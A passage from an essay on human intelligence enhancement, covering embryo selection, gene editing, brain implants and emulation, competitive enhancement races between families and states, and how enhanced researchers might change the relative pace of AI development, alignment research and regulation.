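Later rounds of selection would add less, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. In the extreme case, a laboratory breeds each round from a single chosen embryo, using both eggs and sperm made from its cells. From the third round onwards, the genetic variance among the new embryos halves each time. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the total gain after ten rounds would then be about 50 IQ points instead of 115. Close inbreeding also makes embryos more likely to inherit two copies of variants that are harmless as single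 copies but harmful in pairs. Shulman and Bostrom recognised this problem and proposed starting from many donors, or using part of the selection to remove harmful variants. With many donors, however, the final child would be only distantly related to the couple who raised it.

The score would also lose accuracy. Most of the variants in a score are markers, which predict IQ because people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects the brain. Each round of reproduction shuffles the chromosomes and separates some markers from those variants. After several rounds, the laboratory might be selecting for markers that no longer predicted IQ, and it couldn't check by measuring the embryos' IQ.

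Adding 130 points would give an average person an IQ of 230, far above anyone researchers could have studied to learn what the variants do. The formula assumes that each variant adds the same amount however many others are present. Animal breeding gives this some support. At eight weeks old, modern broiler chickens weigh more than four times as much as a 1957 strain fed the same diet, so selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. But this took breeders decades, they could see the results along the way, and many of the birds have leg and heart problems.

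The worry about enhancement applies even to gains far smaller than 130 points. If laboratories could make healthy eggs and sperm from embryos, four or five rounds of selection at 7 points each would add about 30 points, which is already strong enhancement. This is still conjecture, but the model only has to hold for a much smaller gain.

### Editing and copying

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. No child is known to have been born from an embryo edited to raise intelligence.

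Intelligence is hard to raise by editing because thousands of genetic variants affect it. If each successful edit added a third of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 90 edits in the same embryo. Every edit risks damaging DNA elsewhere, and present techniques can't safely make more than a few. The editor must also find the variants that affect the brain, not just markers that tend to be inherited with them. Markers are good enough for selection because the whole stretch of chromosome is passed on, including the useful variant, but editing a marker alone would have no effect.

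Investors have become interested anyway. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million for research on embryo editing, and another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also entered the field. Both said they aimed to prevent disease. The same year, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing that children would inherit. A moratorium would slow enhancement, but if research on preventing disease went ahead, it would produce many of the tools that enhancement needs.

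*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that cloning an exceptionally able person could give a child an IQ 45 to 60 points above average. Cloning doesn't require a polygenic score, and in that respect it is the most direct route to strong enhancement. But a clone's genes can't be better than the donor's, many countries ban the practice, and few couples want to raise a stranger's clone. Cloning is likely to remain rare, according to the paper.

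### The wait for children to grow up

All these methods produce a baby, who would have to grow up before contributing. A child conceived in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate at about 25, in the early 2050s. A few very able children might do useful research at 18, but that would save only seven years. Helping to write a constitution might have to wait until the child was 40.

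Methods that don't yet work would take longer. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed in 2016–17 that choosing among hundreds of lab-grown embryos was more than five years away and repeated selection more than ten. Almost a decade later, neither is available. If repeated selection became safe in 2036, a laboratory would need about two more years for four rounds, and the first children would become researchers in the early 2060s. MIRI expects AI to have overtaken people well before then.

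Shulman and Bostrom expected simple embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. The first selected generation would be small and only slightly more intelligent than its parents. Most of the effect would come when that generation had children.

### Methods for adults

Enhanced adults could use their extra ability much sooner than children born after embryo selection, although even an adult who suddenly became cleverer would need years to learn a new field. But the evidence for large gains in adults is much weaker than the evidence for embryo selection, where at least the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

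Doctors already edit genes in patients. They treat sickle cell disease by taking out blood-forming cells, editing them and putting them back. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by delivering a custom gene editor to his liver. The brain is much harder to reach because the blood-brain barrier keeps out most of the particles that carry editing tools, and raising intelligence would mean altering billions of cells without killing or damaging many of them. Editing an adult's genes would also have a smaller benefit than editing an embryo's, because many of the variants that affect intelligence do so by guiding how the brain grows, and in an adult that growth has already happened. No trial has raised a healthy adult's intelligence by gene editing.

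Brain implants have made more progress, mostly in restoring abilities that patients had lost. In 2024 a paralysed man received a 1,024-electrode implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink and learned to move a computer cursor by thinking. Other implants have translated brain signals into words for people who can't speak. In small experiments, epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains did better on memory tests when researchers stimulated the right area at the right moment. The memory results make better memory a plausible goal, but they come from people with epilepsy and provide little evidence about reasoning.

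A healthy person can already consult a computer using their eyes and fingers, so an implant has to offer more than quicker access to facts. Increasing someone's capacity to think might take a million or more connections, while present devices have a few thousand at most. Engineers would also have to know what signals to send, and nobody knows how to write a program whose output the brain could use as part of its own reasoning. Linking one brain to another might avoid that problem, since each brain would supply signals that neurons can learn to interpret, but it is unknown whether two linked people would think better than two people talking.

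Whole brain emulation would replace a particular person's brain with a computer simulation that thinks as the brain did. If it worked, the simulated person could run faster on faster computers, and a thousand copies could work at once without having to grow up first. Emulation could therefore produce the largest gain of any method, with the shortest wait after it first worked. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how connections change over minutes and days, which learning depends on. Nobody has emulated a mouse, and there is no sound basis for predicting when emulating a person might work. Partial success might give engineers a brain-like AI before it produced an enhanced human.

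## Why enhancement might become a race

The third step of the argument is that competition could lead parents and governments to create superintelligent children, because each party would keep enhancing for fear of falling behind the others. Few parents would otherwise set out to have such a child, and few governments would ask for a whole generation of them.

### Too much enhancement or too little

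Suppose two parties, such as two families or two countries, each decide whether to enhance. A party that enhances makes an absolute gain, a, such as managing its own affairs better, which doesn't depend on anyone else. It also makes a positional gain, p, at the other party's expense, as when one child wins a scholarship that the other would have won. The other party may receive a benefit, b, for instance from having a better doctor in town. Enhancement also has drawbacks, c, which include the money spent, discomfort and medical risk.

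A party that enhances alone ends up with a + p − c, and the other ends up with b − p. If both enhance, the positional gains cancel out and each gets a + b − c. Two sets of invented values lead to opposite results:

| Who enhances | a = 2, p = 4, b = 0, c = 3 | a = 1, p = 0, b = 4, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one | 3 for the enhancer, −4 for the other | −2 for the enhancer, 4 for the other |
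| Both | −1 each | 2 each |

With the values in the middle column, enhancing makes a party 3 points better off whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if the other doesn't enhance, and −1 instead of −4 if the other does. So both enhance, and both end up worse off than if neither had. With the values in the right-hand column, enhancing makes a party 2 points worse off whatever the other does, so neither enhances, although each would gain 2 points if both did.

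In general, a party has reason to enhance if a + p is greater than c, but the two parties benefit overall only if a + b is greater than c. People will tend to enhance too much if p is greater than b, and too little if b is greater than p.

A single round of this game wouldn't produce a superintelligence. But once both parties have enhanced, they are level again and face the same choice. If the payoffs haven't changed, they enhance again and each lose another point. The race ends when the loss from enhancing again would exceed a + p, so it can go far only if new enhancements keep appearing that are worth having and bring a loss not much greater than the last. Embryo selection in its present form doesn't meet this condition, because extra embryos soon add very little.

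Real enhancement would mix the two cases, in proportions that depend on how people use their intelligence. A researcher who develops a vaccine keeps a tiny part of its value, so b is far larger than p. A candidate who does better in an entrance exam for a fixed number of places gains only what another candidate loses. The network effects that Anomaly and Jones describe, such as greater cooperation and trust, count towards b. If those effects are as large as they think, the usual danger is too little enhancement.

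Parents choosing for a child would care about a and p and mostly ignore b. They might spend too much on enhancements that help a child pass exams and too little on those that improve patience or good judgement, which may do more for other people. Competition could then produce too little of the kind of enhancement that better institutions might need.

### Enhanced, then out of date

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Sparrow describes an "enhanced rat race" between people born a few years apart. He compares enhancements to phones and cameras, the best of which look dated within five years. If human enhancement improved that fast, someone enhanced before birth would reach adulthood just ahead of younger people with much greater abilities. Today people spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near their peak relative to others. Sparrow thinks this period could shrink to two or three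 years in people's early twenties, when they would be wise to work furiously.

The argument depends on people being unable to update their enhancements. They could swap an old drug for a better one, but embryo selection can't be redone after a person is born. Brain implants might also be hard to replace, because surgery leaves scar tissue and a young child's brain may learn to use an implant in a way that an adult's can't. Even if an upgrade was possible, many people could afford the best available version only once.

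A race can develop even if nobody cares about beating anyone else. Parents could choose an enhancement only for benefits that don't depend on how other children do, and their child would still compete for jobs with people who had a later version. Waiting for a better version would help, but parents can't wait forever. Sparrow concludes that it could be rational both to buy such an enhancement and to want a law against selling it. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices lead to a result that everyone involved would rather avoid.

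Sparrow considers several ways older people might still benefit. The wealth that younger cohorts create could reach them through taxes, but he points out that gains from technology have spread very unevenly so far. Network effects could also help, unless people with different versions of an enhancement could no longer work together, much as an old phone stops running new apps. Advances in moral enhancement might make the young more generous, but nearly everyone would have to take it up, and it could also go out of date.

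Sparrow accepts that people with obsolete enhancements might still be objectively better off than people with none. His case then relies on envy and regret, and on evidence that average happiness in rich countries has not kept pace with income. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute this evidence. Many people would think his argument a poor reason to ban something that made everyone healthier or more capable.

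The argument also depends on the speed of progress. Sparrow concedes that if big improvements took decades, people would fall behind about as gradually as they do now. Since 2019, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos has risen from about 3 IQ points to 6 or 7. A child chosen with the older score would be about 4 points behind a child chosen with the newer one, on average, but would still have a better than 40% chance of having the higher IQ. Repeated selection could widen this gap. If laboratories learned to add another round of selection, worth 7 points, every few years, children born four rounds apart would differ by 28 points on average, and the older child would have less than a 10% chance of having the higher IQ.

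Sparrow is mainly concerned with how unpleasant such a society would be, but parents' demand for enhancements matters more to the question of superintelligence. Each new set of parents would want the latest version and would help pay for the next. This can explain why people would keep buying better enhancements, but it doesn't show that better ones would always be available, because Sparrow assumes rapid technical progress and explicitly leaves aside the possibility of runaway growth.

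### Do people enhance because others do?

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested one part of this idea in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*. In January 2022 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 6,823 Americans. Weighting the answers to match the population reduced the effective sample to 3,805. They randomly assigned each person to questions about polygenic embryo screening, gene editing of embryos, or a preparation course for the SAT, a college admissions exam.

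Respondents had to imagine that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3 to 5 per cent. For the two genetic services, they also had to imagine that the procedure was safe and that they were already having IVF. The researchers told some people, again at random, that one in ten people in their position used the service, and told the rest that nine in ten did. Everyone then said how likely they were to use it, from 0 to 100 per cent.

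| Service | Average likelihood of use | Increase when told nine in ten instead of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 34% | 4 points |
| Embryo screening | 43% | 5 points |
| SAT course | 69% | 4 points |

All three increases were statistically significant, so people seem more willing to enhance when they believe others are doing it. But the effect is small. The share of other people using embryo screening rose by 80 points between the two versions of the question, and willingness rose by only 5 points. If real behaviour followed the same pattern, every 100 extra families who chose screening would draw in about six more, those six would draw in less than one, and the effect would die out. A race would sustain itself only if every 100 families drew in at least another 100.

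The survey may understate the pressure, because reading a line in a questionnaire is much less worrying than seeing a neighbour's child pull ahead. It also asked people to imagine nearly everyone's chances rising from 3 to 5 per cent, which is impossible because top colleges have a fixed number of places. If users stayed five-thirds as likely to get in as non-users, and one family in ten used the service, a user's chance would be 4.7 per cent. If nine in ten used it, a user's chance would be only 3.1 per cent, barely above the original 3, and a non-user's would fall to 1.9. Parents would then be paying mainly to keep their children's chances from falling.

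Parents in South Korea have taken a race of this kind a long way without any biotechnology. Most schoolchildren there have private tuition, largely because their classmates do. The government banned private tuition in 1980, but families evaded the ban, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2000.

Public opinion on embryo screening shows the same tension between private choice and public worry. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found high approval and interest among American adults, but also high concern about the effects on society. In a second sample, people who read a list of concerns before answering were less likely to approve and more likely to be unsure, so many of these opinions may not be firm. Approval also depends on the purpose of screening. In an American survey described in the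 review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, 72 to 77 per cent approved of screening for health conditions, but only 30 to 36 per cent approved of it for other traits.

Disapproval of a technology may fade once it works. Meyer and colleagues report that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60 per cent supported it and said they would consider using it.

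### Rivalry between states

Countries have more reason than families to care about relative position, since an army's strength matters mainly in comparison with its enemy's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which discusses an AI arms race, models a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 1, equal progress on both sides makes neither safer. In the two-party game's first set of values, enhancing gives a party 6 points before costs and takes 4 from its rival, so ψ is two-thirds.

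In *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Miller predicts how such a race could start. If eight-year-olds regularly mastered calculus only in China, he writes, the United States would almost certainly do whatever it took to raise the intelligence of its next generation. The host of the blog that ran his forecast as a guest post was sceptical. She suggested that a country that bred brilliant mathematicians might find that they wanted to do mathematics and had little interest in serving its ambitions.

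History offers some support for Miller's prediction. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, rivalry led the United States to invest in its citizens' minds through the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. But the government chose education, which greatly benefits people besides the student, and the effort didn't escalate without limit.

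Armed forces enhance their members in modest ways. American air force pilots have taken amphetamines, and later modafinil, to stay awake on long missions. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded six teams to develop brain–computer links that healthy troops could use without surgery. In 2020 the French defence ministry's ethics committee approved research on "augmented soldiers", and the minister argued that France had to prepare because others might have fewer scruples. Her reasoning is typical of a race, but these programmes aim at alertness and faster control of machines, which are much smaller enhancements than a gain of 30 IQ points.

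There is no public evidence that any state selects embryos for intelligence, but rules on polygenic screening already differ between countries. According to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, Singapore doesn't permit it, some people have used it in China, and a few companies sell it in the United States. In 1984, Singapore's government gave some children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions, hoping that educated women would have larger families. The policy was so unpopular with voters that the government dropped it the next year, even though it worried constantly about the small country's talent.

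### When enhanced people improve enhancement

A race could also speed itself up. I. J. Good's argument that clever machines would design cleverer ones applies in principle to people, since cleverer geneticists might find better ways to have clever children. Bostrom's 2014 book has a simple formula for this sort of feedback, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, gives as

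rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into raising intelligence. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a further gain requires.

Whether feedback causes an intelligence explosion depends on how fast resistance grows. Suppose effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence rises at a constant rate. If resistance grows faster than that, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting cleverer.

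The formula is true by definition, so it can't predict anything until someone estimates the resistance separately. It also treats intelligence as a quantity that can double, but IQ scores can't be meaningfully doubled. The formula is most useful for comparing methods.

Bostrom expects further gains from nutrition and public health to quickly become harder, because little is left to gain once children are well fed. He expects gains from genetic methods to become easier at first, as techniques improve, and then harder. With brain emulation, progress would probably become easier after the first success. Until then, engineers have to scan brains and interpret the images, which takes expensive equipment. Afterwards they could make improvements by changing software, which should be easier until diminishing returns set in there too.

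The formula also leaves out the roughly 25 years that children take to become researchers, which slows genetic methods further. If each turn of the loop made researchers 20% more productive, the four turns that fit in a century would roughly double their productivity (1.2⁴ is about 2.1). Emulated researchers could start work as soon as a new version ran properly. If each turn took them a year, the same 20% gain would multiply their productivity by about 83 million in a century. The gain would certainly not stay constant for that long, but the comparison shows how much the delay matters.

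Faster thinking could shorten the turns further. An emulation that ran 100 times as fast as a human brain would do five years of thinking in 18 days, although it would still have to wait for any experiment involving living cells. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 6* cites, similarly objects to the idea of an explosion on the grounds that faster thinking wouldn't speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

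Repeated embryo selection would make each step larger, but it wouldn't remove the delay. Unenhanced researchers could keep improving the method in the meantime, so genetic enhancement might still advance quickly, though without much help from the people it produced.

Enhanced researchers would speed up progress only slightly at first in any case. If one in a hundred researchers in reproductive genetics were enhanced, and each was a fifth more productive than the others, the field would move 0.2 per cent faster. *Superintelligence 6* also questions whether more effort reliably brings faster progress. Government spending on renewable energy jumped in the early 1980s, but the indicators of progress it examines show surprisingly little response. The paper acknowledges that this is one quickly checked example, but it is still a reason not to assume that progress will closely follow effort.

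### What racers give up for speed

A race can do harm before anyone reaches superintelligence, because competitors may skip precautions to save time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed this problem for teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five main quantities:

- the number of teams, n
- each team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ
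- the safety level that each team chooses, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- the importance of capability, μ, which is high when cutting corners gains a team little
- enmity, e, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability s the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.

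Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the benefit of cutting the corner is εse/μ. The cost is a slightly greater risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when benefit and cost are equal, at

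s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
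|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about capabilities have neither reason to take risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

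The model assumes that teams calculate their best choice exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed 338 people playing a race game. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

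The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, but that effect was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. These patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment because the researchers found them after the planned tests had failed.

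Armstrong and colleagues write that their model could cover other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. A race to enhance cognition would create the same temptation to cut corners. A careful laboratory would follow its first enhanced children for decades before treating thousands more, but a laboratory that feared a rival might not wait.

Other parts of the model carry over less well. Building the first powerful AI might settle who wins, but a clinic that adds 7 IQ points just has a better product than one that adds 5, and the other clinic can copy it. A failure would harm particular families and the laboratory's reputation rather than ruin every competitor at once, so a reckless laboratory would suffer more from its own mistakes. Nobody would know how well an enhancement had worked until the children were old enough to take tests, so for years the competitors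 would be close to the state of ignorance that is safest in the model. Emulation fits the model better, because the first team to succeed could make thousands of copies at once.

### A race that spreads to AI

Another possible danger is what might be called a cross-over race, in which AI developers or governments hurry to build AI because other people are enhancing humans. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that developers might fear losing their lead to enhanced people, or fear that enhanced people would find a way to stop them. A government might push harder on AI if a rival was enhancing its own citizens and refused to share the method.

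Such a race could start even if enhancement didn't work, as long as enough people believed it would. It could begin decades before any enhanced child grew up. If it did, AI would arrive sooner, while the children who might have become safety researchers were still at school. Of the ways genetic enhancement could raise the risk of unfriendly superintelligence, this one could take effect soonest.

Fear of an enhanced rival might have the same effect as adding a team in the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*. With μ = 2, enmity of 1 and no information about capability, a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to one in three. But this comparison gives a distant rival the same weight as a present one. AI developers already compete with firms that may release a better system within months, while an enhanced child conceived this year is unlikely to be a serious competitor before the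 2050s. The added pressure is probably slight now, but it would grow if someone found a fast way to enhance adults.

Governments plan further ahead and may also have fewer alternatives. A country that had banned embryo selection for moral reasons couldn't quickly match a rival's enhanced generation, but it could spend more on AI. Banning one technology could then increase work on a more dangerous one.

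### What could stop a race

In the two-party game, a race stops if p falls or c rises far enough. Governments can lower p by reducing how much depends on coming first, for example by funding more places at good universities. They can also spread the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to study an arrangement in which AI firms would share very large winnings. A firm that expects part of a rival's prize loses less if the rival wins, so enmity falls. Among five teams with no information, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent in the table above.

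The closest equivalent for enhancement is to offer it to everyone for free, which would reduce the advantage rich children have over their classmates. It wouldn't help any of these children compete with those born later with a better version, and Sparrow argues that keeping a whole population up to date would be enormously expensive even where it was possible. A government could instead favour enhancements that people can update or remove.

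Laws can raise c. Sparrow argues that societies can stop a useful technology, and points out that they have often failed to develop things that science had made possible. Enhancement is easier to regulate than many technologies because it needs doctors, who depend on licences, and expensive research, which governments often fund. About 70 countries already prohibit editing the genes of future children, according to Meyer and colleagues. But couples can travel to a country with looser rules, and South Korea's experience with private tuition shows how hard parents will work to get round a ban.

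Rival states would need an agreement to avoid a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. That is plausible if they believe the technology could destroy the winner too, because the expected harm would then outweigh any advantage over rivals. This reasoning supports a moratorium on enhancement less strongly, because enhancement looks much less likely to ruin the country that adopts it.

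An agreement will also hold only if countries can find out whether their rivals are cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms and assumes that each firm sees the others' internal capabilities only after a delay. Embryo selection might stay hidden for longer, since a government could run a programme through ordinary IVF clinics and nobody can recognise a selected child by sight.

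But slow methods make late discovery less serious. If one country secretly begins selecting embryos and its rival finds out and follows three years later, the first country's oldest selected children will still be toddlers. Its lead will still be about three years when they start work in their twenties, so it has little reason to cheat. With emulations, a country that discovered a rival's programme three years late might have no time to respond.

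## How smarter researchers would change the pace of AI and of AI safety

Enhanced people could bring dangerous AI closer just by being good at AI research, even if they weren't superintelligent. They could also be good at alignment research, or at persuading governments to act. Whether they would raise the risk depends on which of these efforts they sped up most.

### Three finishing dates

A simple model with invented figures shows why relative speed matters. Suppose that at today's pace people are 20 years from building dangerous AI, 25 years from solving alignment, and 18 years from effective regulation, meaning rules that reliably stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Suppose also that regulation takes 18 years however clever researchers are, because it depends mostly on persuading politicians and the public. The dates, in years from now, are then:

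| Speed of research | Dangerous AI | Alignment | Regulation | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 | 25 | 18 | Regulation |
| Both twice as fast | 10 | 12.5 | 18 | Dangerous AI |
| AI twice as fast, alignment three times | 10 | 8.3 | 18 | Alignment |

At today's pace, regulation arrives two years before dangerous AI. If AI research and alignment research both go twice as fast, AI still arrives before alignment is solved, and it also arrives eight years before regulation. AI arrives before regulation once research goes a little over 11 per cent faster. At today's pace, alignment takes 25 years and AI takes 20, so for alignment to come first, enhancement has to multiply the speed of alignment research by more than 1.25 times as much as it multiplies the speed of AI research.

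The harm in the second row occurs only if regulation would otherwise have succeeded. If regulation needed 22 years, AI would arrive first even without enhancement. Doubling the speed of all research would then bring the disaster forward by ten years without making it more likely.

Enhancement also couldn't speed up research straight away. If the effect begins after T years, the speed-up for alignment must be more than (25 − T)/(20 − T) times the speed-up for AI research. This ratio is 1.5 after ten years and 2 after 15, because alignment has less time to close the same five-year gap. A late start also makes it harder for AI research to overtake regulation. It would have to go more than 25 per cent faster if the effect began after ten years, and more than 67 per cent faster after 15. Children from embryos selected today wouldn't be researchers until the early 2050s, after all three dates.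 The model therefore matters most if AI takes much longer than 20 years, or if someone finds a quick way to enhance adults.

### Bostrom's case for enhancement

Bostrom's 2014 book approaches the question through differential technological development, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. Bostrom argues that it matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances, even if, as a common objection holds, someone will build any useful technology sooner or later. He also notes that scientists raise this objection to proposals to cut a field's funding, but hardly ever to proposals to increase it.

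The idea has since reached policymakers through work such as *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, but it's often hard to say which technologies it favours. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) reports that some people think brain–computer links are obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others think they are obviously dangerous, and Nielsen notes that companies or governments could use them to control people. When Bostrom introduced the principle in 2002, he listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. He also listed superintelligence, partly because it might protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. We can't use the principle to decide whether enhancement is protective until someone has compared its effects on each danger.

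Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in some dangerous condition. For example, each year that rival countries have nuclear weapons brings some chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends once the transition is over. Crossing a minefield carries a step risk, and crossing it twice as fast doesn't halve the chance of stepping on a mine.

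Faster progress reduces state risks if it brings the world to a safer condition sooner. If the yearly chance of a fatal war is 0.1 per cent, the total risk is 4.9 per cent over a 50-year wait, but 2.5 per cent if progress halves the wait. But building superintelligence may be a step risk, which speed alone does not reduce. The outcome would then depend on how well people have prepared. Bostrom thinks present state risks are low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger, while ten more years of preparation could help a great deal.

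*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's notes on the book, includes a challenge from Kenzi Amodei to the view that present state risks are low. Amodei points to the "Great Filter", which is whatever prevents nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread visibly through space. If that filter still lies ahead of humanity, ordinary existence may be more dangerous than it looks. The notes also mention a reason for speed unrelated to extinction. Most people alive today will die within a century, and advanced technology might save some of them.

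The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study an acceleration that affects every sector equally. It may raise the risk per year at first, but the world spends less time at each level of technology, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. They conclude that acceleration usually makes it less likely that a catastrophe ever happens, unless policy failures are extreme enough or acceleration itself adds enough risk. Both exceptions could apply to AI, because regulators in the model above act no sooner when research speeds up, and AI is itself the new danger. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* contrasts their result with the work of the economist Chad Jones, who finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI just for economic gain.

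Enhancement would leave less time to prepare, but people could do more with each year. Bostrom thinks the net effect depends on the problem. If a new weapon made every war a threat to humanity, people might need decades of experience to learn to keep the peace, and enhancement that brought the weapon sooner would make things worse. He thinks controlling a superintelligence instead takes theory and foresight, because nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion beforehand.

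If AI arrives early only because all thinking has sped up, people will have done as much work on alignment by then as they would have otherwise. Bostrom expects them to have done more, because he thinks alignment depends more on exceptional insight, whereas AI developers can learn a lot from experiments. Cleverer people may also be quicker to recognise that the problem matters. And those who build a superintelligence would be better at applying the available solutions and improvising any that were missing. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable, at least with respect to this risk.

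To test the argument about insight in the model, suppose enhancement halves the time that thinking takes but leaves experiments as slow as before. If thinking takes up 40 per cent of the time in AI research and 80 per cent in alignment research, dangerous AI arrives in 16 years instead of 20, and alignment is solved in 15 years instead of 25, a year before it is needed. But if thinking takes up only 40 per cent of the time in alignment research too, alignment takes 20 years and is solved four years after dangerous AI arrives.

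In 2014 few AI systems were capable enough to be useful for alignment experiments. Researchers now test many of their ideas on working models, so trial and error plays a larger part than Bostrom expected. This makes alignment easier to work on, but it weakens his reason for thinking that enhancement would help alignment more than it would help AI development. His argument remains stronger for any alignment problem that appears only in systems too dangerous to experiment on.

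Research on enhancement could also speed up AI before it enhanced anyone. Bostrom calls this kind of link a technology coupling. Attempts to emulate a brain would reveal a great deal about how brains learn and store information, and AI developers have borrowed from neuroscience before, as they did with the first artificial neural networks. Genetic selection carries less of this risk, since researchers can use a polygenic score to predict intelligence without knowing how the brain produces it.

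### The case for a slower world

Muehlhauser came to the opposite view in 2013. He agreed that enhancement might make understanding more important relative to computing power in AI development, but doubted that this would change the outcome. He thought it would be very hard to reserve enhancement for safety researchers. He suggested this might work if the technique carried something like a 10 per cent chance of cancer, because few people outside that group would accept that risk. A more attractive technique would spread widely, so he expected enhancement's most important effect to be faster growth and faster science in general, which he thought was probably bad for safety.

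This view owed much to Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, from June 2013. Yudkowsky argues that developers can build unsafe AI from many separate pieces, so a bigger workforce helps them a lot. Safe AI requires a longer chain of insights, each of which depends on the last, so extra people help less. Unsafe AI probably also benefits more from raw computing power, which economic growth makes cheaper. He would rather live in a world due to build unsafe AI in 2055 than in one due to build it in 2035.

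Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, later put figures on this idea in *A note about differential technological development*. In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of those freely among themselves. The other 100 consist of four problems that can be worked on in parallel, but each takes 25 years from start to finish. If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If finishing the other 900 person-years of work brings AI two years closer, there isn't.

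Enhancement could make this better or worse. If it produced more researchers who worked no faster than today's, AI might arrive in 24 years while the four problems still took 25. If it let each researcher think twice as fast, the four problems would take 12.5 years. Even if AI then arrived twice as soon, in 13 years, alignment would be ready six months before it.

Katja Grace had made a similar point in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, her reply to Yudkowsky. If productivity rises and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then complete work that would otherwise have passed through several people, each of whom had to learn what the last one knew. This should favour research that has to be done in sequence. She grants that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up thinking. That problem doesn't apply to enhancement,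 which acts on thinking directly.

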